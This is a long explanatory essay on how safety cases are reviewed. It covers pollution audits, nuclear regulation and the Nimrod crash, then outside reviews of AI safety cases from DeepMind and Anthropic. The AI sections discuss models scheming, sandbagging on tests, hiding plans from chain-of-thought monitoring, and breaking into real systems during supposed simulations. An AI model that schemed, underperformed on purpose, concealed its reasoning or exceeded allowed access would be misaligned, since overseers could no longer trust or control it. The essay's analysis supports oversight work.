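Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%.

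Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more honestly under the new one, in which factories could not choose their auditors and somebody might check the auditors' work. So the improvement came from the new rules, not from hiring more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average reduction is also sensitive to a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% cuts it by about half.

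The experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported readings jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They think the parts depend on one another. A higher fee without checks would make cheating more profitable, and checks would achieve less if factories could still choose lenient auditors.

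### Judgements that nobody can measure again

The Gujarat system worked because a second team could measure the same chimney again. Nobody can do this for the claim that a reactor vessel will burst less than once in 10 million years. A second assessor can read the same safety case, but the two may agree because they made the same mistake, and if they disagree, there is no measurement to settle who is right.

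Bonuses for accuracy could even do harm. If assessors earned more for agreeing with a second reviewer, their safest strategy would be to write what most reviewers would write. An assessor with an unusual objection, which may be the most valuable kind, would lose money by raising it. Any scheme for paying reviewers of frontier AI would face the same problem.

The Gujarat auditors could have found the true number cheaply but chose to report a false one. There is no sign that the assessor on the Cambrian lines or the FAA's engineers on the 787 battery lied. They accepted poor evidence or overlooked an assumption, and changing who paid them might have made little difference.

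Parts of the system could still transfer to railways. A regulator or an industry fund could choose and pay assessors, though random assignment every year would waste the months an assessor spends learning a complex system. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer appointments in such cases. Somebody could also check the factual parts of an assessor's work, such as whether the test records came from the current version of the software. For work that can't be checked this way, Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator might plant a known error in a safety case, which would test the assessor's vigilance without requiring anyone to know the true accident rate.

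### Blame for approving and blame for delay

Many people in the nuclear industry worry instead that assessors are too cautious. An inspector who approves a reactor that later melts down will face an inquiry, while one who spends an extra year on a safe reactor will probably face complaints at most, because nobody can identify the people harmed by the dirtier or more expensive electricity used in the meantime.

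Suppose another month of review would cost the public £50 million in delay and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause £10 billion of damage. The expected benefit is £10 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the review should stop. But the inspector has good reason to continue, because he or she pays none of the £50 million and would share the blame for missing the flaw.

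The argument is sound, but it depends on the 1 in 1,000 chance, which nobody can measure. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the extra month would be worth twice what it cost. People who want faster approval and those who want more caution can each choose a figure that suits them.

### Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce

In 2025 the British government asked the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to propose radical reforms of nuclear regulation. His covering letter to the Prime Minister, in the taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), starts with the problem of blame. Building's *Government-commissioned report says risk-averse policies ramping up prices* summarises the problem as a system that punishes failure but cannot reward success. The taskforce also complained that regulators and operators follow complex procedures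 to protect themselves, so that an "excellent" process can excuse a poor result, and that neither group has an incentive to reduce costs to society.

The complaint about process is fair where results are visible, such as a project's cost or duration. It is harder to apply to rare accidents, where the quality of the process may be the only thing anyone can examine.

Reformers often cite the underwater loudspeakers that would keep fish away from the cooling-water intakes at Hinkley Point C. *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development* (Carbonez, 2026) reports that the system should save less than one salmon and less than one sea trout a year, along with a few hundred other fish at most. It is one of three fish protections that will together cost more than $926 million. This cost comes from environmental rules, so it is not evidence that ONR's safety assessments are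 excessive.

The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations and published a plan in March 2026. It aims to implement them by the end of 2027, according to NEI Magazine's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. The taskforce wanted a single commission to coordinate the many bodies that regulate nuclear projects. Creating it requires legislation, so ONR is acting as lead regulator for now, as it explains in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). The government also intends to merge the defence nuclear safety regulator into ONR.

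Wangmo reports that a September 2026 assessment by the Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some government clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late.

Other critics think the reform is a mistake. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that it rests on assumptions rather than evidence, plays down safety risks and denies any trade-offs. They suspect that the government also wants to sustain the industry that builds nuclear submarines. Their point about trade-offs is a good one. The government promises lower costs and shorter timetables without any loss of safety, which is possible if the existing checks are wasteful. But if a check that looks wasteful is preventing a rare accident, the loss of safety from removing it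 may not show up for decades.

### The American order of May 2025

The United States has gone further. President Trump's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) accuses the NRC, the country's nuclear regulator, of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without regard for the cost. Between 1954 and 1978 the country authorised 133 reactors that were later completed. Of those authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. The order blames the regulator for this, though rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged utilities from building.

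Under the order, the NRC must decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on extending the life of an existing one within a year. It must consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety. It must also cut staff, although the teams that license new reactors may grow.

The order also changes how the NRC is paid. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the president argued that long reviews bring in more fees. This gives the agency some incentive to work slowly and ask more questions, though its reviewers do not keep the money. The order caps the fees to enforce the deadlines, so an unfinished review will eventually cost the NRC money, which gives it an incentive to ask fewer questions. In Gujarat, a flat fee came with independent checks on the quality of the work, but the order has no equivalent.

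By late 2026 the NRC had changed several rules under the order, though more slowly than the order required. It had nine months, until February 2026, to propose its revisions. Its largest proposal, a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, appeared around the start of July, more than four months late (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Three smaller changes became final in the autumn.

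On 22 October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support an application with evidence from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already tested. The president had wanted the NRC to look only at risks that those departments had not already dealt with. The final rule is more cautious, because applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and the NRC will still make its own evaluation (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

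Eight days later, the NRC shortened the hearings in which opponents can challenge a licence. Newsroom America reports that most cases should now take about a year and the simplest about six months.

The third change narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts that Congress created to advise the NRC. The committee will concentrate on important safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supports the change, and experts' time is scarce. But somebody has to decide whether a technology is novel before the experts have looked at it. Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system, which helped it escape attention.

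Finan (2026), of Columbia University, takes a more moderate view in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* than either the president or the opponents of nuclear power. Finan thinks that the problems with licensing procedures and the NRC's capacity are real, but that reforms will last only if they preserve safety oversight and public confidence. A House committee unanimously advanced six bills on these subjects in September 2026, so reform has support in both parties.

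The NRC now has to help nuclear power as well as regulate it, so it could become another NISA, though the comparison is only partly fair. Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. The agency is also changing its rules in public, and commenters sent 136 submissions on the October rule alone, whereas NISA gave way in private and kept no records. The 18-month limit is more worrying, because the rules must allow a reasonably diligent applicant to succeed in that time. A reviewer who still has doubts in the seventeenth month will know that the government would prefer approval.

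## Faults in safety arguments and methods for finding them

An assessor's freedom to object is of little use if the assessor hasn't read the safety case. The independent adviser on the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft signed off the manufacturer's reports without reading them. On 2 September 2006, about 18 months after work on the safety case ended, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded after refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board.

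The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

### The Nimrod safety case

The fire began in a bay low in the fuselage, next to a fuel tank. A duct carrying very hot air had run through the bay since about 1969. Around 1979 engineers added an air-conditioning unit that drew air from the duct in flight, and around 1989 they permanently fitted air-to-air refuelling equipment. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had probably overflowed through a valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped into the bay.

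The valve and the duct were both working as designed. According to *MASSC Issue 3*, guidance from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, there is at least an even chance that no component failed. An analyst who asked only what would happen if each part broke would therefore have missed the danger.

The safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

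The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures by all three. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was both open and unclassified. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE's staff deliberately did not tell the ministry how much was unfinished. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully and accepted the work. It later rated H73 "tolerable".

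QinetiQ never clarified its role. It sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting, and its representatives asked no searching questions. According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, its task manager signed off BAE's reports, or approved their sign-off, without reading them. Counting the open hazards would have required no special knowledge of aircraft.

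Many of the errors were simple. BAE stated that the bay had a fire detection and suppression system, but it had none. It stated that the duct was in use only while the engines were starting, but crews used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, when there had been 30 such leaks in 1988 alone. If the fleet flew, say, 10,000 hours a year, each aircraft would have needed about 3,000 couplings for both figures to be right.

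Aircrew and mechanics could have corrected all of this, but very few people at the Nimrod's base knew the safety case existed. The only computer that gave full access to it was at a BAE site.

Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But 30 years without a fire like the one that later destroyed a Nimrod is strong evidence only that such fires happen less than about once every ten years. For about half of that time, the aircraft also lacked the permanent refuelling equipment that probably supplied the fuel for the fire.

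### Faults that recur

Haddon-Cave listed a dozen shortcomings common in military safety cases. He also endorsed seven "traps" that Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described in 2008. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reprints both lists for its inspectors and adds the problems they have found in nuclear safety cases. The lists overlap heavily, but Haddon-Cave drew on Kelly, so the overlap is only partly independent confirmation. The nuclear list is the most useful check because it comes from a different industry.

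Assuming that a system is safe is the most damaging fault, because it affects how people treat all the other evidence. It commonly leads to what Kelly calls an "apologetic safety case", in which a team starts the safety case after the design is final, finds problems it can no longer afford to fix, and explains why each one is acceptable. The human check that compensated for weak software on the Cambrian lines somewhat resembles this. ONR has noticed that when operators rely on expert judgement, the experts usually conclude that no further work is necessary. An assessor can look for this pattern, because if each of 40 honest, independent judgements had a 10% chance of going against the operator, all 40 would favour the operator only about 1.5% of the time.

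A judgement can also come to be treated as a fact as it passes from one document to another. In one of ONR's examples, an author assumes that two safety systems are far enough apart that a fire would not destroy both. Later chapters treat the separation as established, although nobody has analysed how a fire would spread. An inspector who took a deep thin slice would find that the references lead back only to an opinion.

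Sometimes the documents describe a different system from the one in service. BAE's engineers wrote that insulation kept the surface of the Nimrod's duct cooler than the air inside it. But some stretches of duct had no insulation, and elsewhere the insulation had gaps or was in poor condition. ONR finds the same problem in nuclear plants that have aged or been modified many times.

Omitted hazards can go unnoticed even when every statement in the safety case is true. Kelly gives the example of a diagram containing the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, citing the project's hazard list. A team that has overlooked the worst hazard can truthfully make this claim, because the claim covers only identified hazards. ONR also warns about analysing hazards separately when one can cause another, as an earthquake can cause a tsunami.

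A team can also count the same safety margin twice. Suppose engineers are unsure how much heat the fuel in a storage pool gives off, so they specify cooling for 20% more heat than their best estimate. A test then shows that the pumps remove 15% less heat than they should, and the team replies that the 20% margin covers the shortfall. The cooling can handle 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02 times the estimated heat, so only 2% is left for the uncertainty that the margin was meant to cover. In ONR's view, the greater the uncertainty, the less of a margin anyone should try to reclaim.

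Auditors may miss all of these faults if they check only the procedure. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled a former railway inspector's evidence to the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. The inspector had said that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

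Length and presentation can hide faults too. Haddon-Cave complained of consultants who padded safety cases to give them a "thud factor" and justify the invoice. Many teams now draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to the reasoning and evidence supporting them. A diagram can make a gap easier to spot, but Haddon-Cave had seen some yards long, and Kelly warns that a complex, colourful one can make both the people who draw it and the people who read it overconfident.

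### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is flawed. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. People who set out to write one will look for evidence that supports the conclusion and explain away evidence that doesn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. They can always find favourable evidence, even if the system is unsafe. Leveson would rather have engineers look for and remove ways the system could cause harm, from the start of the design.

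Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that research has shown it to be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* gives the fullest reply. Wilkinson regulated offshore oil platforms in Britain and helped set up Australia's offshore safety regulator. He accepts the point about confirmation bias and says this is why both countries rely on a regulator to challenge each safety case. He adds that detailed rules have a similar weakness, since they encourage people to believe that anyone who follows them is safe. Leveson gave no source for her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, and Wilkinson says published North Sea data do not support it.

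Wilkinson seems right about the accident rates. His reliance on the regulator is less convincing, because regulation works only if somebody challenges the safety case. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, and the ministry's own regulations required the safety case. Kelly observes that organisations recognise the need for people who can write safety cases but often overlook those who can criticise them. Even a skilled critic who begins with the developer's account may adopt its assumptions, so Dallas tells nuclear inspectors to list their expectations before reading it.

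Other defenders argue that writing the reasons down makes bias easier to detect. Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, notes that industries already had safety standards before disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire and the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion, but in his view they lacked a systematic examination of safety. A contributor to an engineers' mailing list similarly argues in *Measurement + Control* that any demonstration of safety invites confirmation bias, and that explicit reasons help to combat it. The same writer admits that "that's not proper use" is becoming a weaker defence because so many teams have written their arguments after the event.

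In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another contributor reports seeing no systematic bias among the assessors they know. This is one person's impression of respected colleagues, whose biases may be hard to notice. The contributor also says that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both safety-case rules and ordinary aviation certification, which suggests that abolishing the safety case would not remove confirmation bias.

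Haddon-Cave's position is closer to that of safety cases' defenders than people who cite the Nimrod against safety cases often suggest. He called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them, but rename them "risk cases" to stop people assuming safety. He wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also agreed with Kelly and John McDermid, another York researcher, that a case should include an argument that the risks are under control and a statement of where they are not.

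Much of Leveson's objection would be met if the people writing a safety case started early and had to publish the best reasons for thinking they were wrong. Her criticism is strongest when a company writes the case after finishing the design and needs it to conclude that the design is safe.

### Testing a short argument

Kelly published a procedure for reviewing safety arguments in 2007, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) includes it. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, then checks that it is properly constructed, then checks that it contains enough information to be judged, and finally tries to defeat it.

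The Nimrod case can supply a simplified argument to practise on. Its top claim is that a fire in the bay will not destroy the aircraft, for three reasons:

- Fuel rarely enters the bay, because a coupling leaks only once in a million flying hours.
- Fuel in the bay would not catch fire in flight, because the duct is hot only while the engines are starting.
- Any fire would go out, because a detection and suppression system protects the bay.

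The argument looks strong on a first reading because a fire has to get past three separate barriers. It is also properly constructed, since every claim has a reason and none of the reasons is circular. The third step of Kelly's procedure raises a question about the leak rate. If the rate is for one coupling and the aircraft has 100, one of them will leak about every 10,000 hours.

The reviewer can then test each inference by assuming the evidence is true and asking whether the claim follows. For example, even if couplings leak only once in a million hours, fuel could still enter the bay often by another route.

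The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built this kind of check into Assurance 2.0, a method they proposed in 2020 that researchers have since applied to AI. They want authors to write down the condition that makes each inference valid, as a "side-claim", and to support it with evidence. The side-claim and the other supporting claims, if true, should guarantee the conclusion. In this example, the side-claim would be that couplings are the only source of fuel in the bay. Anyone who had seen fuel spill from the valve during refuelling could have contradicted the side-claim, but only if someone had shown it to them.

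The next job is to list defeaters, and this argument has at least four.

| What the defeater attacks | The defeater | How a reviewer could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| The inference from couplings to the whole bay | Fuel can also arrive from the refuelling valve | Read reports of earlier spills |
| The evidence on leaks | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988 | Read the maintenance records |
| The claim that fuel would not ignite in flight | The duct also supplies air conditioning | Ask the aircrew |
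| The claim that a fire would go out | The bay has no suppression system | Look inside the bay |

Under Assurance 2.0, authors record each defeater and how they answered it, so that later reviewers do not have to start again. Some doubts will remain, and somebody has to decide explicitly whether they are small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument finished when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. An author can game this standard by listing only the doubts that are easy to answer, so someone outside the project should add to the list.

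A reviewer can also ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The Nimrod, for example, had gone 30 years without a fire in the bay. The chance of such a record would be e^(−0.03), or 97%, if the true rate were one fire in 1,000 years, and e^(−1), or 37%, if it were one in 30 years. The record is therefore only 2.6 times as likely at the lower rate, and a reviewer who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 72% confident in the lower one. Counting only the 16 or so years after the permanent refuelling equipment was installed reduces this to about 63%.

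Looking into the bay is much better evidence, because a reviewer would almost certainly see a suppression system if there was one and would almost never see one if there wasn't. QinetiQ's signature should not have changed anybody's opinion, because someone who signs without reading will sign a bad report as readily as a good one.

Finally, the reviewer can build a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. For the Nimrod, the top claim would be that a fire in the bay will eventually destroy an aircraft. Fuel enters the bay from leaks and refuelling, the duct is hot enough to ignite it and has gaps in its insulation, and the crew cannot reach the fire or put it out. Nearly all the evidence for this was available before the crash.

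A counter-case uses confirmation bias to find problems, because its author has a reason to look for evidence that the system is unsafe. The decision-maker can then compare two arguments instead of checking one for flaws. But a determined reviewer can write a frightening counter-case about almost any system, so its evidence needs as much scrutiny as the original's. If the reviewer fails to write a convincing one, that is only mildly reassuring, since they may have lacked information or imagination.

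### What researchers have measured

Few people have tested whether reviewing safety arguments works. The best-known study of the arguments themselves is *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues. They examined three real safety cases, from air traffic control and nuclear waste disposal, and found faulty reasoning in them. They compiled a list of 33 fallacies, in eight groups, from these faults and a survey of general logical fallacies. The list includes arguing from ignorance, leaving out important evidence and relying on an unrepresentative sample.

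Three safety cases are far too few to show how common such faults are. Greenwell and colleagues also had no independent way to confirm that each passage they marked was a fallacy, or that it mattered. A system may be safe even if its safety case is badly argued.

NASA has sponsored broader surveys. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill, drew on more than 50 publications and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. ("Assurance case" is a wider term than "safety case" and also covers properties such as security.) It sorts the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits of assurance cases. A survey of this kind can show why practitioners value assurance cases, but not whether systems with them have fewer accidents.

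*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) is based on interviews with only nine people. They generally found assurance cases useful for explaining safety arguments to colleagues in other specialisms, but complained of poor software tools and a shortage of experienced staff. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review on offshore oil, written for the British regulator, which found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how companies identify and control hazards. In some cases this was because nobody at the company had examined the operation systematically before. Opinions about the effect on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

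Researchers have also proposed formulas for calculating confidence in a whole argument from confidence in its parts. There is little evidence that any of these formulas would give trustworthy results if ordinary safety engineers used them.

Agreement between reviewers would be easier to measure than accident rates, but no large study seems to have measured how often two qualified assessors find the same faults in the same safety argument. Two reviewers are enough for a rough estimate of how many faults both have missed, using a method that software inspectors borrowed from biologists who count wild animals. Suppose one reviewer finds ten faults, another working separately finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first one's ten faults, or 40%. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the faults, there are 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. Together they have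 found 14, which leaves about six.

The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. It will be too low if both reviewers miss the same kinds of faults.

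## Who reviews frontier AI safety arguments today

Outsiders have reviewed only a few safety arguments for frontier AI. In April 2026 a team that had examined one of Google DeepMind's safety cases wrote that the closest comparable work it knew of was METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Developers bring in outsiders for many other checks, which are easy to mistake for reviews of the safety argument.

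### Arguments, models and policies

| Kind of check | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a safety argument | Do the reasons and evidence justify the conclusion? | METR asks whether a staff survey can show that a model is unable to replace a researcher |
| Model testing | What does the model do in these trials? | METR measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model |
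| Policy check | Did the company do what it promised? | An auditor looks for the record of a safety review that the company's policy requires before release |

METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than an earlier model on tasks whose results can be checked. Anthropic could cite that result in a safety argument, but the result doesn't show whether the argument is sound. A company can also keep every promise in a safety policy that is too weak.

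The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, sorts outside assessments by their purpose:

- Confirmation checks the developer's own work. Assessors may repeat its tests, ask whether the tests measure the right thing, or follow the whole chain of reasoning from the results to the conclusion.
- Robustness means that assessors apply methods of their own, including attempts to defeat a model's safeguards.
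- Supplementation gives the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, such as a specialist who designs a biology test.

The only item on this list that amounts to assessing a safety case is what the Forum calls a holistic review, in which reviewers follow the whole chain of reasoning. The Forum wants them to look for circular arguments, selective use of favourable data, and places where the developer has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. It also warns that the documents describe the system as its designers intended it, which may not be how it works in practice. The Nimrod safety case likewise described the aircraft as intended rather than as it actually operated.

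The Forum is describing what its members do or are considering rather than setting a standard. In its account, the developer decides when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessment goes.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. This kind of argument avoids the harder question of whether the model has such goals.

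DeepMind first argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth as good as that of the most capable humans, and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It supported this claim with published research and its own analysis of threats. It then argued, based on tests on simplified tasks, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If the first claim is right, lacking either ability would prevent the model from causing severe harm by scheming.

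DeepMind listed several reasons its own safety case might fail, including doubts about human oversight. It called these reasons important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. It also released its tests for others to use.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed the argument using Assurance 2.0, a method in which authors justify each inference and record each doubt. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four months of full-time work for one person. They had limited contact with DeepMind. One of its researchers clarified the main claim before the project began, and DeepMind was able to comment on a draft near the end.

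After some background reading, the review went through these steps:

1. Each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns.
2. The team examined its purpose, scope and logic.
3. They built their own model of the system, since DeepMind had not published one.
4. They brainstormed ways in which an AI model could cause severe harm and worked out four of them in detail.
5. They weighed the evidence, read the research that DeepMind cited and searched for counter-examples.
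6. They wrote three counter-cases.

The reviewers worked alone first and discussed their views afterwards because they wanted to avoid groupthink and to form their own view of the dangers before adopting the developer's. Dallas gives nuclear inspectors similar advice.

In the least useful step, two reviewers tried to weigh each piece of evidence by estimating how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found that this made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they published no numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

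### What the reviewers found

Several of the faults were visible before anyone looked at a test result. The main claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm, but the safety case never defines "severe harm". Elsewhere DeepMind has described it as harm on a scale that matters to humanity and left it to society to decide what qualifies. The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

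The safety case also does not describe the system, so a reader cannot tell whether the claim covers only the language model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. DeepMind was just as vague about the setting, writing that the case applies to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Search, Android and Gmail. The amount of evidence needed depends heavily on which is meant.

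The safety case also does not explain what would make it invalid. It relies on the model lacking situational awareness, which developers are working to increase because it makes models more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say what behaviour would show that the argument no longer held.

The reviewers then challenged the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops almost all human employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause such harm. DeepMind described its support for this claim as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making an analogy.

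Barrett and colleagues offer two counter-examples, in which nobody at either company was hiding anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a software error caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million.

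The CrowdStrike failure refutes the claim as DeepMind worded it. The Knight Capital example is weaker, because the loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both were also accidents, whereas the safety case is about deliberate harm by a model. DeepMind could probably fix the claim by limiting it to deliberate harm, but it would then need evidence that oversight reliably stops people who intend harm.

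For both abilities, the reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show the ability on DeepMind's tasks. They thought the results only weakly supported the claim the argument needed, that the model lacks the ability in real use.

Both sets of tests also assume that the model was not "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly. If it was, the evidence about stealth and the evidence about awareness could both be unreliable. The reviewers criticised DeepMind for offering no proof that the model had not sandbagged. It is hard to see how any developer could fully prove this today, so this may be a reason to rely less on such tests as well as to improve them.

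The first counter-case combines these objections to the tests. The second is that DeepMind relied on human oversight without specifying what it consists of, and that a human employee is a poor comparison for a model, which works faster and at a much larger scale. The third is that testing a product is never enough when failure could be severe, and that DeepMind should also have provided evidence about its processes and organisation.

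The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard they thought right for deciding whether to deploy a model, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose or had meant it as research. If it was research, the vagueness about who would use the model matters much less. They praised the safety case's clear structure and thoughtful tests, and DeepMind's openness about its doubts, and wrote that the gaps reflect the state of the field. The main text of their paper does not report how DeepMind responded to the draft.

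The paper also presents the review as a demonstration that Assurance 2.0 works. This is not an independent test, because Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the paper, helped create the method. The review does show that outsiders with no privileged access can find substantial faults in a few months. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact, the reviewers might have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing definitions before doing anything else. The review appeared ten months after Google's June 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, too late to affect the decision to release the model.

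### METR's access to Anthropic

METR has had much closer contact with the developer it reviews. Anthropic released its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with a review by its own staff and one by METR. The report covers "sabotage", meaning actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

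| Date of METR's review | Subject | METR's view of the conclusion | A main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agrees that the risk is very low | The models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic allows for |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible | Little evidence limits what the model can do |
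| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 automating research | Agrees that the risk is very low | Anthropic's evidence does not establish this |
| November 2026 | Automated research by the models Anthropic had in July | Agrees that the risk was low | The models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

Anthropic gave METR the unredacted pilot report, its internal review and samples of test data, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one.

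One item on the checklist concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Reading this reasoning is one way to notice a model planning something harmful. But if training has rewarded or punished what the model writes there, the reasoning may look more innocent than it is. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report.

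A reviewer who only read the document would probably have missed this, because Anthropic itself did not know. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to find out whether their accounts matched, but it managed to interview only one, whose account was broadly consistent. METR could not check Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power went into each model.

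Preparing evidence for a reviewer can expose mistakes too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

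The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. In March, METR had accepted that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. The break-in happened in a test, so METR's statement about public use was correct. But a lack of known incidents is evidence of low risk only to the extent that people have looked for them.

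### The survey of 16 employees

METR's sharpest criticism is of a survey Anthropic ran of its own staff. Anthropic wanted to show that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, because a model that could might speed up AI development dangerously. Most of the tests for this had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so.

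METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that three of the 16 had at first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It did not question the other 11 in the same way. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that one of the five never directly gave a negative answer, so "none of the 16" was wrong.

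The survey's wording was also a problem. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "less than 50%", so an estimate of 40% would have counted as evidence of safety. Staff also read at the start that the survey was one of the main ways of deciding whether the model had reached a particular danger threshold.

Even a clear no from 16 randomly chosen employees would have been weak evidence, because the 95% upper bound on the share of all staff who disagreed would still have been about 17%. The employees might also all be wrong. METR's earlier experiments had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

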